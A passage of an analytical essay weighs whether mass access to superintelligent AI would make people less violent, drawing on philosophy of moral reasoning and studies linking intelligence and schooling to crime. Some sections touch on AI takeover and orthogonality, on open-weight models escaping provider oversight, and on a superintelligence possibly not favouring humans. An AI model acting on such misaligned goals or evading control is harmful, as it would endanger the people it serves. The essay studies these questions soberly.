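# Would giving everyone superintelligence make people less violent?

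## The argument and its premises

Some people expect human beings to become less violent once everyone can use superintelligent AI, a view called the moral-improvement argument. They reason that people with a superb adviser will think more clearly and behave more decently. People will also have more to lose, because they will live much longer, and less to fight over, because they will want for little. The argument concerns what people would do to each other, which would remain an open question even if every machine were perfectly obedient.

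The question has become practical in 2026 because companies are planning to give everyone very capable AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the company's goal is to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as ...". Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, promised everyone on Earth a personal AGI, meaning an AI roughly as capable as people across the board. Meta's 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* predicted that a personal superintelligence would help its owner be a better friend and become the person he or she aspires to be. No other company statement has come as close to promising better people, but someone could become a better friend without becoming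 less likely to kill.

### Terms

Superintelligence is an AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Mass access means that nearly everyone can use it for their own ends, through a company's service or by running a model themselves.

The difference between a service and a private copy matters a great deal for violence, because a company that runs a service can watch for misuse and cut people off. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic banned the accounts of Yemeni soldiers who had used its model, Claude, to help design missile-guidance software. If the soldiers had been running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without its maker's supervision, on their own hardware, there would have been no account to ban. Open-weight models are becoming more capable. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*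 (2026), Meta said in August 2026 that it was opening the weights of a model named Muse Glimmer and would later open those of a version of its Muse Spark 1.2. A service can also resemble a private copy. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Mark Zuckerberg from the same month, includes a plan for a private mode in which the company could not see what its users do, which would leave it with little evidence of misuse to act on.

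Access to superintelligence also gives people less power than control over it would. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that Altman's principles would give end users AGI while allowing OpenAI to remain a central provider. A provider can ration, alter or withdraw the service, and no user has comparable power over the provider.

Violence is deliberate physical harm to people, from assault and homicide to terrorism and war. Its frequency and severity need separate measures because one can fall while the other rises. If people carried out half as many attacks but the average attack killed three times as many people, deaths would rise by half. Whether people had become "less violent" would depend on whether the term refers to attacks or deaths, and most people who ask the question probably care about both.

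The effect also depends on whether the violence is personal or organised. A man who stabs his neighbour in a quarrel acts on his own anger. A conscript who shells a town may feel no anger and may think the war is wrong, but he fires because his officers have ordered it and will punish him if he refuses. Making individuals wiser or calmer could affect the stabbing directly, but it could affect the shelling only through the people who give such orders and those in a position to disobey them.

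"Moral" is the most ambiguous word in the argument. It can refer to a person's judgement of what is right or wrong, how strongly that judgement motivates them to act, or what they then do. A husband can believe that hitting his wife is wrong, feel ashamed of it, and still hit her again the next time he is drunk. A man with no scruples can avoid violence all his life because he is afraid of prison. A bomber who believes that God or history requires the bombing has strong moral motivation but mistaken moral judgement.

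### The six premises

With those terms in place the argument comes to this:

1. Access to superintelligence makes people reason better.
2. Better reasoning makes people more moral.
3. More moral people are less violent.
4. Longer lives give people more to lose, which makes them less willing to risk violence.
5. Abundance removes motives for violence.
6. Greater power to do harm does not outweigh these gains.

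The argument fails if any of premises 1 to 3 is false. Its weak spot is the word "moral", which must mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is most plausible as a claim about judgement, since someone who reasons well should notice when his principles contradict each other or when he makes an exception for himself. But premise 3 is most plausible as a claim about motivation, because a belief that never moves anyone to act doesn't restrain anyone. If better reasoning improves only people's judgement, and motivation is mainly what holds them back from violence, then the conclusion doesn't follow, even though each premise can sound right by itself.

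Premises 4 and 5 do not depend on people becoming more moral. Someone who expects to reach 150 might walk away from a knife fight out of self-interest, and someone with all the money he wants has no reason to rob a shop, even if he sees nothing wrong with theft. So proving that intelligence does not improve people's morals would remove one line of support but leave the other two. All three depend on premise 6. If it is false, the world could become more dangerous even if the first five premises are true.

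A shorter argument that intelligence leads to peace does not need premises 2 and 3. Clever people may avoid violence because it seldom benefits them. This is a claim about prudence, and it would need different evidence. We would expect clever people to be peaceful where violence would have bad consequences for them, but no more peaceful than anyone else where it would not.

### Who holds which premise

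None of the writers below defends all six premises. Each asserts part of the argument, often in passing.

The plainest statement linking intelligence with peacefulness comes from Majid Rafizadeh, an Iranian-American political scientist, in an October 2026 column for Arab News. In his opinion, "the most intelligent people one encounters tend to also be among the kindest", and among the most peaceful. He thinks they see more readily how violence harms other people and, through cycles of conflict, themselves. This is roughly premises 2 and 3, plus an appeal to prudence. He offers no data for it. He also says he is not using the traditional definition of intelligence, but does not give his own. If his definition already includes seeing things from another person's side and disliking needless suffering, then intelligent people are kind more or less by definition, and we can't infer from his claim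 what would happen to someone who merely gained access to a brilliant problem-solver.

Rafizadeh is mostly writing about machines. His remark about clever people leads to the question of whether an intelligence far beyond ours would find cruelty and domination self-defeating, and he answers, "We simply do not know". He doesn't predict how people would change if they had such a system to consult.

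In *Why I Co-Authored a Book with ChatGPT*, Jamie Metzl (2026), a technology futurist and biotechnology investor, argued that AI could help us live more morally. As an example, he described asking OpenAI's model GPT-5 to draw on all of philosophy, religion, and indigenous and humanist tradition, and to name the ten rules most likely to produce love, peace, mutual respect and justice "if sincerely followed by all people". GPT-5's list included treating every being with compassion, doing no harm, and resolving conflict with fairness and forgiveness.

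The list is good, but almost all violent people have already heard that they should do no harm. Metzl's prompt asked for rules and stipulated that everyone would sincerely follow them, so the exercise is about moral judgement and assumes moral motivation. He seems well aware of this. "These technologies are morally agnostic," he said on *The Eleventh Commandment*, an episode of the podcast Keen On, adding that "the determinant is us". The publisher's description of his book, *The AI Ten Commandments* (2026), similarly states that partnership with AI can foster peace and understanding if we are ready to listen. Metzl, then, claims that AI can help people who already want to be better, which is more modest than premises 1 and 2 together.

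Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist who also comments on AI, is bolder. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, published as *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (Shapira, 2026), he says he expects superintelligence to leak out to everybody instead of staying with one owner, and he advises people to let it guide them as an "ultra wise sage". This is close to premise 1, although a person who follows good advice need not reason any better than before. But he bases his prediction about violence on a different claim, that a superintelligence that still depended on humans to build its data centres would "upgrade" them to be more peaceful, more intelligent, less impulsive and healthier. He mentions genetic engineering and joining machine parts to human bodies as ways to do this.

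If people received Israetel's upgrade, any resulting peacefulness would come from the upgrade rather than from access to AI. Philosophers distinguish cognitive enhancement, which improves people's thinking, from moral enhancement, which improves their motives or conduct. Israetel's upgrade combines both, and the machine chooses what it includes. It could work even if premise 2 were false, because a treatment that made people less impulsive would not have to persuade them of anything. However, the people who most need to become less aggressive may be slow to agree to it.

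Israetel also gives a version of the prudential shortcut. He says a very clever person who cared about nobody else would probably end up running a large company, because killing people brings in so little. He means this as an analogy for how a machine would behave, but it also applies to people. The argument depends entirely on killing being unprofitable, but it has been profitable enough for some gang leaders and heads of state.

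Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects nearly everything that premises 4 and 5 require, but he does not support the whole argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, medicine could defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He is also hopeful, though less confident, about very fast growth in poor countries. Even if all of this went well, he thinks, humans would still be a threat to each other. He thinks AI will structurally advance health and relieve poverty, but he sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", because conflict has two sides and AI can help both. He grants a historical trend from technology and economic growth towards democracy and peace, though he calls it very loose and recalls that people at the start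 of the twentieth century thought they had put war behind them.

Other passages in the same essay lean the other way. Amodei expects neuroscience to help people who are quick to anger, and is tentatively optimistic that it may find a way to treat psychopathy. He suspects that better mental health would ease many social problems. At the end of the essay, he suggests that basic intuitions of fairness and cooperation are hard to argue with and build on one another in a way that destructive impulses often do not. He suggests that humanity was therefore already heading towards the rule of law and democracy, at least as a statistical tendency, and that AI could bring it there sooner. This resembles premise 2, applied to whole societies over long periods. But Amodei also warns that the outcome will take a struggle, and his own strategy for peace relies on a coalition of democracies gaining military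 superiority, which suggests that he does not expect people to become gentle.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, does not settle the matter. In it, he lists global peace among the fields in which he had suggested AI could contribute to enormous advances, a more optimistic summary than his original wording supports. Just before that, he casts doubt on premise 6, warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether our social and political systems have the maturity to wield it.

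*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), argues that an explosion of AI research could bring much longer healthy lives and enough abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. The same explosion could also bring new bioweapons and drone swarms, and whoever controls superintelligence might take over. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no guarantee that the benefits will take care of the dangers, and their paper largely urges people to prepare for the dangers in advance.

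Premise 4 therefore has little support. Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse foresee long lives, but they do not argue that long-lived people would be more careful with each other. Premise 5 has only slightly more support. Rafizadeh remarks that human intelligence evolved under scarcity and competition and is still tied to them, which suggests that scarcity may be an underlying cause of violence. But an inherited drive does not vanish when the shortage that shaped it ends, so his remark supports the case against premise 5 at least as much as the case for it.

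### Kind machines and balanced power

Two other claims often travel with the moral-improvement argument, and either could be true if it were false.

Rafizadeh's main suggestion is that superintelligent machines would themselves be kind, and Israetel argues for this at length. He regards human morality as game theory that evolution has built into our feelings, and infers that a machine with a deeper grasp of game theory would be more moral than we are. If he is right, a superintelligence might refuse to help its user hurt somebody, and violence could fall even if the user became no more moral. That protection would be weaker with an open-weight model, because its owner can retrain it. Israetel also says he worries more about people controlling superintelligence than about it controlling itself. That worry is hard to reconcile with the moral-improvement argument, in which people direct superintelligence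 and become more moral as a result.

The other claim is that widely shared power keeps the peace even if nobody improves. Altman and Pachocki call a future with broadly distributed power the safer one, and Zuckerberg argues in his essay that safety comes from people with competing interests checking each other. Someone can believe this while thinking that human nature is fixed and not very nice. The claim doesn't depend on premises 1 to 5, but it is relevant to premise 6, because the greater power to do harm matters less if defenders armed with superintelligence can reliably stop attackers armed with it. Altman concedes that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and says that society will need countermeasures that work against any pathogen.

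## Whether better reasoning leads to better morals

Many philosophers have believed some form of premise 2, that better reasoning makes people more moral. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher best known for his defence of animals, set out the current version in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argues that natural selection made our ancestors care about their kin, about people who returned favours and, more weakly, about their own group. Reasoning then extended that concern beyond what natural selection favoured, because people who live together have to justify their conduct to each other.

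Suppose a hunter keeps the best cut of a deer and the others object. Saying "I want it" gives them no reason to agree. He needs a reason that they could accept too, perhaps that he made the kill, but then a rival who kills the next deer can claim its best cut for the same reason. The hunter ends up with a rule that applies to everyone equally. Singer thinks the same need for impartial reasons arises between groups. Once the hunter has granted that his interests don't count for more just because they are his, somebody can ask why his tribe's interests should. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on cannot know in advance how far it will take them. His own reasoning led him to the view that an animal's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a human.

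The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker borrowed the escalator metaphor for *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), his book on the decline of violence. Big Think's *Blogging Better Angels* summarises his version: anyone who wants decent treatment has to argue that it is wrong for others to hurt him, and by the same argument it is wrong for him to hurt them. Pinker expects free and well-informed people who reason together to reach similar conclusions eventually. Hendrickson (2013), in *Swords into Syllogisms*, quotes a passage in which Pinker compares them to biologists, who could hardly have failed to discover that DNA has four bases. He likewise thinks that no society could go on justifying slavery or the burning of heretics under enough disinterested scrutiny.

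Hendrickson, who was reviewing the book, replies that swapping the pronouns achieves less than Pinker thinks, because a rule can be consistent without treating people as equals. In an example he takes from the philosopher Gary Gutting, a man of high rank may strike a man of low rank, who may not strike back. The high-ranking man is consistent if he agrees that he would have to take the blow if their positions were reversed. Most of us think this rule is wrong, but we can't show that by finding a contradiction in it.

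Singer answers that the nobleman owes the commoner a reason the commoner could accept, and "I was born higher than you" isn't one. But this only matters to a nobleman who needs the commoner's agreement. Pinker more or less concedes this when he says reason favours non-violence under two conditions. People must care about their own well-being, and they must live among others who can affect it and can follow their reasoning. Nearly everyone meets the first condition, but a dictator with a loyal army may not meet the second.

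Pinker also argues from game theory that clever people will see the advantage of cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In one version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and his victim gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets more by cheating (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who reason this way both cheat and get 1 each. But if each knows that the other reasons exactly as he does, they will make the same choice and get either 3 each or 1 each, so they should cooperate. Big Think reports that Pinker calls this insight superrationality, and that he cites experiments in which people with higher IQs cooperated more. The insight applies only when the two sides reason alike and can hurt each other. It doesn't apply when a strong man robs a weak one, because the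 victim can't hurt him.

### The moral Flynn effect

People took thousands of years to notice this seemingly simple logic, and Pinker's explanation is that they have become better at the kind of thinking it requires. In the 1980s the social scientist James Flynn noticed that IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade since the early twentieth century. Test publishers had hidden the rise by resetting the average to 100 every generation or so. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, explains in Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* that this Flynn effect, taken at face value, means an average person today would have scored about 130 a century ago.

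Nearly all of the gains came in two kinds of question, one about abstract patterns and the other about what things have in common. Scores for vocabulary, arithmetic and general information hardly moved. One question of the second kind is what dogs and rabbits have in common. A person who thinks abstractly answers that both are mammals, while a person who thinks concretely answers that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. As an example of concrete thinking, Flynn often cited the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Russian peasants. Luria asked them to imagine that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and then to say what colour bears would be at the North Pole. They replied that they had only ever seen brown bears.

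Pinker suggested that practice with hypothetical cases had improved moral thinking along with test scores, and he called this the moral Flynn effect. For example, people who won't suppose for the sake of argument that bears are white may also be unwilling to suppose that they are somebody's slave. Pinker claimed only that the idea was "not crazy", but Shermer, writing in Reason, thinks the effect is real. He compares the Golden Rule to rotating a shape in your mind, since you have to put yourself in the other person's place and work out how your action would feel to them. In his view, people who learned to group dogs and rabbits together as mammals also became better at grouping black and white people together as human beings.

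Some of Shermer's evidence is good but limited. He cites a study by the psychologist Ian Deary and colleagues, which found that British children with higher IQs at ten were more likely to hold anti-racist and socially liberal views at thirty. The twenty-year gap makes it unlikely that the views caused the scores. But all these children grew up in the same country at the same time, and the cleverer ones may simply have absorbed what educated people around them thought. Such views aren't always moral, since educated people in 1910 often approved of eugenics. Shermer also links intelligence to attitudes such as support for free trade and dislike of government job schemes, but whether these are moral improvements depends on your politics.

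He also relies on a 2013 experiment in which the psychologists David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano found that reading literary fiction made people better at judging others' emotions. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with many more participants and found no such effect. Even if the effect were real, it would be weak evidence that reading fiction makes people more moral, because a con artist also needs to know what his victim is feeling.

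Pinker's own examples of past "moral stupidity" include intelligent men, which is a further difficulty for his argument. He quotes Theodore Roosevelt, who said that nine out of ten good Indians were dead ones, and Winston Churchill, who remembered colonial wars as jolly. Roosevelt wrote dozens of books, and Churchill won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Hendrickson makes a similar point about the sadistic inquisitors of earlier centuries, saying Pinker has persuaded him "that these were nasty fellows, but not that they were stupid". Pinker could reply that Roosevelt and Churchill reasoned well about their own race and never extended the reasoning to others. That seems right, but it means that they had the ability and did not use it, and they might not have used more of it either. Whether violence fell when IQ scores rose is a separate, historical question.

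### Reason and what people want

The standard philosophical objection to premise 2 comes from David Hume, who argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that we can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what we want, but that reason alone cannot make us want anything. He thought it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Someone with that preference would be monstrous, but could have it without making any mistake about facts or logic.

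Hendrickson's example of reasoning in the service of cruelty is Heinrich Himmler's 1943 speech to SS officers at Poznań, in which he argued them out of their natural sympathy for the Jews they were murdering. Himmler complained that every German agreed with the policy in general but then wanted an exception for one decent Jew he knew. His listeners had a vile principle and made humane exceptions to it, and he wanted them to become consistent by dropping the exceptions. Singer's escalator starts from a decent principle and removes the selfish exceptions, so consistency improves people only if their principle is better than their exceptions to it.

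The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended Hume's point from people to all possible minds in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom thinks the thesis surprises us because the only intelligent minds we know are human. He gives the example of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their brains are nearly identical, and they are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds, even though they seem about as different as two people can be.

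Pinker accepts much of this when he writes about machines. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he argues that a superhumanly intelligent robot would have no particular reason to enslave anyone, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something." By the same argument, it would have no particular reason to be kind. This view is compatible with the moral Flynn effect only because of his two conditions. If reasoning makes humans more peaceful, it is because they already want to stay alive and unhurt among other people who want the same, and reasoning alone did not give them that wish.

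### Knowing what is right and not caring

Hume's argument allows that moral knowledge may motivate people differently from other knowledge. If you learn that a bridge is unsafe, you will avoid it only if you want to live, but perhaps nobody can really understand that an act is wrong without feeling at least somewhat reluctant to do it. Philosophers call this view internalism. Externalists hold that a moral judgement motivates people only if they also have a separate desire, such as a wish to do what is right.

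The two camps argue over an imaginary figure called the amoralist. He takes an old woman's savings and agrees that this was wrong, but he doesn't care that it was. He isn't confused or ashamed, and he wasn't giving in to temptation. Externalists think such a person is possible. Internalists such as Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), deny that he is making a real moral judgement. Smith compares him to a blind person who has learned to apply colour words correctly without having seen a colour.

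Even if internalism were true, premise 2 could still be false. Better judgement would automatically bring some better motivation, but not necessarily enough to outweigh anger or greed. Internalism also makes real moral judgement harder to acquire. Suppose a superintelligence teaches the amoralist every argument in ethics until he can repeat them all without error, and he still doesn't care. An externalist will say that he now knows what is right, while an internalist will say that he still doesn't quite know, but the old woman's savings are at equal risk from him either way.

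The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, accepts that a smarter agent should usually know more about morality. He mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those scientists, including Einstein, were Jewish and had reason to oppose the Nazis however good they were at abstract reasoning. Two other German winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, publicly praised Hitler in 1924, when they were under no pressure to do so.

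Dung's main argument is that moral knowledge need not change what an agent ultimately wants. Imagine a person whose only final goal is for their football team to win. They learn that another goal would be morally better, and they have the power to adopt it. But they would judge the change by their current goal, and by that standard it is a bad idea, because they might end up helping the other side. An agent can therefore know what is right and be able to reconsider its aims, yet in most situations have no reason to revise them.

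Dung directs this against the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who point out that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable, and infer that a superintelligence surely could too. Dung replies that being able to ask does not give an agent a motive to act on the answer. He also considers an objection that combines moral realism, the belief that there are objective moral facts, with internalism, the belief that anyone who recognizes those facts is necessarily moved by them. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent being would discover the moral facts and be motivated to act on them. Dung rejects this objection too, because even if both assumptions were true, a weak moral motive could lose to a strong contrary one.

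Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three routes by which intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well. It might do so because good treatment serves its other aims, because it has acquired a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or because it has come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that these routes were insufficient or unlikely to arise unless designers deliberately provided for them and the right preconditions were in place.

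Treating others well because it pays depends on their ability to watch, punish and reward, as Joshua Fox argued in a talk that Lincoln Cannon describes in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). Fox doubted that we would have this ability with a superintelligence. Neighbours, employers and courts have it with most people, which is one reason most of us behave, but that reason lapses when nobody is looking. A lasting disposition to treat others well can also pay, because merchants prefer a partner who is honest by habit to one who decides each time whether to cheat. This preference only helps honest people if others can tell them from frauds, and a clever fraud is harder to spot. Valuing other people's welfare for its own sake would be enough to make someone treat them well, but it is a final goal, so on Hume's view intelligence cannot produce it from nothing.

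### What people bring with them

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that almost all humans start with some sympathy for others, which reasoning can extend. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it is compatible with a strong link between intelligence and kindness among the minds that have actually evolved. Bostrom's point that Arendt and Hill had very similar minds supports this reply, since such minds probably respond to many of the same considerations. But by the same measure, their minds were also very similar to that of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust whose trial Arendt reported.

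Dung's football supporter also differs from real ones in having a single final goal. A real supporter wants his team to win, but he also wants his children to admire him and his friends to think him fair, and he would hate to see a player crippled. If someone shows him that his conduct on match days conflicts with these other aims, he has reasons of his own to change, which a creature with a single final goal would lack. People have many vague aims that often conflict, so an argument can give them reason to act differently.

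There is some evidence that argument can change what people do as well as what they say. In an experiment that Singer published in 2020 with the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Bradford Cokelet, 1,143 university students discussed the ethics of either eating meat or, for comparison, giving to charity. Before the discussions, 52 per cent of campus purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. This result is encouraging for Singer's view, although choosing a different lunch is much easier than controlling one's temper.

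Sympathy also limits how far the reasoning can go. Hendrickson prefers the view of the eighteenth-century Scottish moral philosophers, and later Darwin, that people can widen their concern for others only after looking after those nearest to them. He uses one of Singer's own examples, in which a son pays for the care of his mother, who has Alzheimer's disease, when the money could go to Oxfam. Hardly anyone would blame him, whatever an impartial calculation might recommend. If morality rests on feeling to this extent, better reasoning should make people less cruel to strangers well before it makes them treat strangers like family. Less cruelty is enough for premise 2, because people can refrain from killing strangers without loving them.

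If the circle of moral concern does keep widening, the results may be bad for some of those inside it. The philosopher David Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, imagines a superintelligence with a godlike ability to take others' perspectives. He sees no reason why it should favour humans in particular, and he doubts that a benevolent one would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to continue in our present form. A human could reason similarly. Someone who becomes convinced that slaughterhouses are atrocities has improved by Singer's standard, but that conviction may also give them a reason to burn one down.

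### Whether intelligence is one thing

The argument so far has treated "better reasoning" as a single thing that a person can have more or less of. Pinker disputed a similar assumption about machines in September 2026, in a letter declining a public debate with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks AI could well exterminate humanity and who had challenged him to it. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) objects, among other things, that predictions of doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, running from animals through dull and clever humans up to superintelligence. In Pinker's view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

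Alexander answered that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his case needs nothing more philosophical than that. He compared Pinker's objection to denying that a cruise ship is bigger than a person because size can be measured in several ways. He also pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise as a general factor, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. For AI models, he cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

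Pinker has not conceded. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), his November reply, opens with a scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before it kills everyone. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the exchange, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. Robbins also asks Alexander "Smarter at what?", a question that applies to premise 2 as well.

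Alexander has the stronger argument about machines, because a general factor accounts for so much of their performance and the models have kept improving at nearly everything. But tests of grammar and programming do not measure what a model or a person cares about, and a high score on an ethics exam would show only good judgement. Alexander's own fear also makes sense only if a highly intelligent mind can lack kindness.

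The Flynn effect also shows that abilities can improve at different rates even when people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. In any given year, people who are good at abstract patterns tend to have large vocabularies. Yet over the twentieth century, scores on abstract patterns rose sharply while vocabulary scores barely changed. Superintelligent help could likewise make people far better at planning and engineering without making them much better at noticing when they are treating someone unfairly.

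### What premise 2 needs from people

If premise 2 is restricted to humans, it can be true even if the orthogonality thesis is too, but it then depends on more than reasoning. People must already have sympathy for others, or a wish to be able to defend their conduct to them, which reasoning can then extend. They must apply their reasoning to their own behaviour, which Roosevelt failed to do with the people his country had conquered. Their principles must also be decent enough that following those principles more strictly makes people kinder, which was not true of Himmler's audience.

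Most people probably meet these conditions well enough for better reasoning to improve their moral judgement. For it to restrain them too, their sympathy or wish to be fair must be strong enough to prevail when they are angry, frightened or drunk, and nothing in Singer's or Pinker's argument implies that better reasoning would strengthen these motives. Singer's argument also assumes that people need each other's agreement, but a hunter much more powerful than the rest of his tribe could keep the whole deer without justifying himself to anyone.

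## Whether more intelligent people are less violent

If better reasoning makes people gentler, more intelligent people should already be less violent than others. On average they are, at least judging by convictions. The largest study comes from Sweden, where nearly every man used to take an intelligence test on conscription at about eighteen, and where a national register lists criminal convictions. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked test scores to convictions for 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. It counted convictions up to 2009 for homicide, assault, robbery, threats and similar offences, but excluded sexual crimes.

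The army scored its test from one to nine, with an average of five. Among men with a brother in the records, those with a violent conviction averaged 3.8 and those without averaged 5.2, a gap of about ten IQ points. The share of men with a conviction fell all the way up the scale, so the pattern doesn't come only from men with very low scores.

### Comparing brothers

Clever boys often have other advantages, such as patient parents or a quiet neighbourhood, that could explain why they stay out of trouble. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, growing up with a single mother and the size of the town, the link between intelligence and convictions hardly changed. But census data give only a crude picture of a childhood, so they also compared 119,195 pairs of full brothers who had grown up together, to see whether the brother with the lower score was more likely to have a conviction.

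Between full brothers, the one with the higher intelligence test score was less likely to have a violent conviction, but the link was only about half as strong as among the men overall. The coefficient for test scores shrank from −0.19 among all the men to −0.10 between full brothers. About 6.6 per cent of the men had a violent conviction. Compared with a man at that average risk, a man who scored one point higher on the nine-point scale would have a risk of about 4.5 per cent using the first coefficient and about 5.4 per cent using the second. The coefficient was −0.13 for half-brothers who grew up together and −0.16 for half-brothers who grew up apart, so something about sharing a home seems to explain part of the link.

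Measurement error causes some of the shrinkage. Luck affects any test score, and it accounts for more of the difference between two brothers, who tend to be similar, than of the difference between two strangers. Frisell and colleagues calculated that this alone would probably have reduced the coefficient for full brothers to between −0.14 and −0.17. The rest of the fall suggests that family background explains part of the original link, but they conclude that most of the link remains.

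The link between test scores and violence that remains when brothers are compared may not be caused by intelligence. Brothers also differ in self-control, and Frisell and colleagues point out that their method cannot separate intelligence from other traits that full brothers share to about the same degree. A boy who can't sit still may do badly on the test and also be quick to hit people, and in that case making him more intelligent would not make him less violent. Still, comparing siblings is a demanding test. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a Finnish study of more than 650,000 people, compared siblings and found no causal link between family income and arrests for violent crime, whereas the link with test scores in Sweden weakened but did not disappear.

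Among people with psychopathic personalities, higher intelligence may go with more violence. Frisell and colleagues mention some clinical studies that found this. The evidence is thin, but Hume would have expected this result. Psychopaths care little about other people, so a more intelligent one is better able to get what he wants and no more reluctant to hurt someone for it.

### Why schooling reduces crime

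Researchers can't raise the intelligence of randomly chosen people, but governments have come fairly close by changing how long children must stay at school, because schooling raises test scores. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of school adds between one and five IQ points.

In *The Effect of Education on Crime*, Lochner and Moretti (2002) used the fact that American states changed their school attendance laws at different times between 1914 and 1974. Two boys from the same state, born a few years apart, might have had to stay at school for different lengths of time for reasons unrelated to their characters. Lochner and Moretti then used census records to see which men were in prison decades later. An extra year of schooling reduced a white man's chance of being in prison on census day by about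 0.1 percentage points and a black man's by about 0.4. For comparison, about 0.8 per cent of white men and 3.6 per cent of black men who had not finished high school were in prison.

The census doesn't record the prisoners' crimes, so Lochner and Moretti turned to FBI arrest figures. Where the average man in an age group had one more year of schooling, police made almost 30 per cent fewer arrests for murder and assault, 20 per cent fewer for car theft and about 6 per cent fewer for burglary. Arrests for robbery hardly changed. Arrests for rape went up, and they could not explain why. They suspected that educated women might report rape more often, but found no sign of this in survey data.

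The moral-improvement argument depends heavily on how schooling reduces crime, and better reasoning is not the leading explanation. Lochner and Moretti attribute much of the effect to wages. A man with a decent job loses more by going to prison, and they calculate that the extra pay from a high-school diploma could by itself account for a fall in arrests about as large as the one they observed. This might also explain why murder and assault fell more than burglary, since violent crimes carry the longest sentences. They also think school may make people more patient.

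There is some evidence that better reasoning isn't the main reason schooling keeps men out of prison, although the study it comes from doesn't present it that way. The study used a survey that followed young Americans for years, and it adjusted for family background and scores on a military aptitude test. The link between schooling and prison was about as strong as in the census, which had no test scores. If schooling worked mainly by improving reasoning, adjusting for the scores should have weakened the link. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many of the young people took the test before they had finished their education.

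School also keeps teenagers occupied. American arrest rates for men peak at about eighteen, so a law that keeps boys in class until then covers some of the years when they are most likely to be arrested. In *Why does education reduce crime?*, Bell, Costa and Machin (2022) studied the reforms that American states made between 1980 and 2010. Crime fell while the boys were in school and stayed lower after they left. The paper attributes the lasting effect more to "dynamic incapacitation" than to better education: a boy who doesn't start stealing cars at seventeen has no criminal experience to build on at twenty. Bell and colleagues found the same pattern in Queensland, Australia, which raised its school leaving age in 2006. Wages probably matter less in these later reforms than in the earlier ones, because most teenagers already stay on voluntarily, and VoxEU's *Why education reduces crime*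 suggests that keeping the rest in school longer may do little for their pay.

However, time off the streets is a better explanation for theft than for violence. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared school days with days when schools closed for teacher training, and reported in 2003 that teenagers committed 14 per cent less property crime but 28 per cent more violent crime on school days. School gives teenagers less opportunity to steal, but it also brings together those who dislike each other.

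So schooling seems to reduce violence in the long run, which gives people who want less violence a good reason to support it. But this is much weaker evidence that superintelligence would do the same. An AI tutor could teach a seventeen-year-old everything he would have learned in class and still leave him free all afternoon, and what he learned would raise his wages only if employers still wanted to pay for it.

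### Cooperation in repeated games

There has been a more direct test of the self-interested version of the argument, that intelligent people avoid violence because it seldom benefits them. Pinker used a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which a selfish player always does better by cheating. If the same two people keep meeting, even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate, because his partner can punish him next time.

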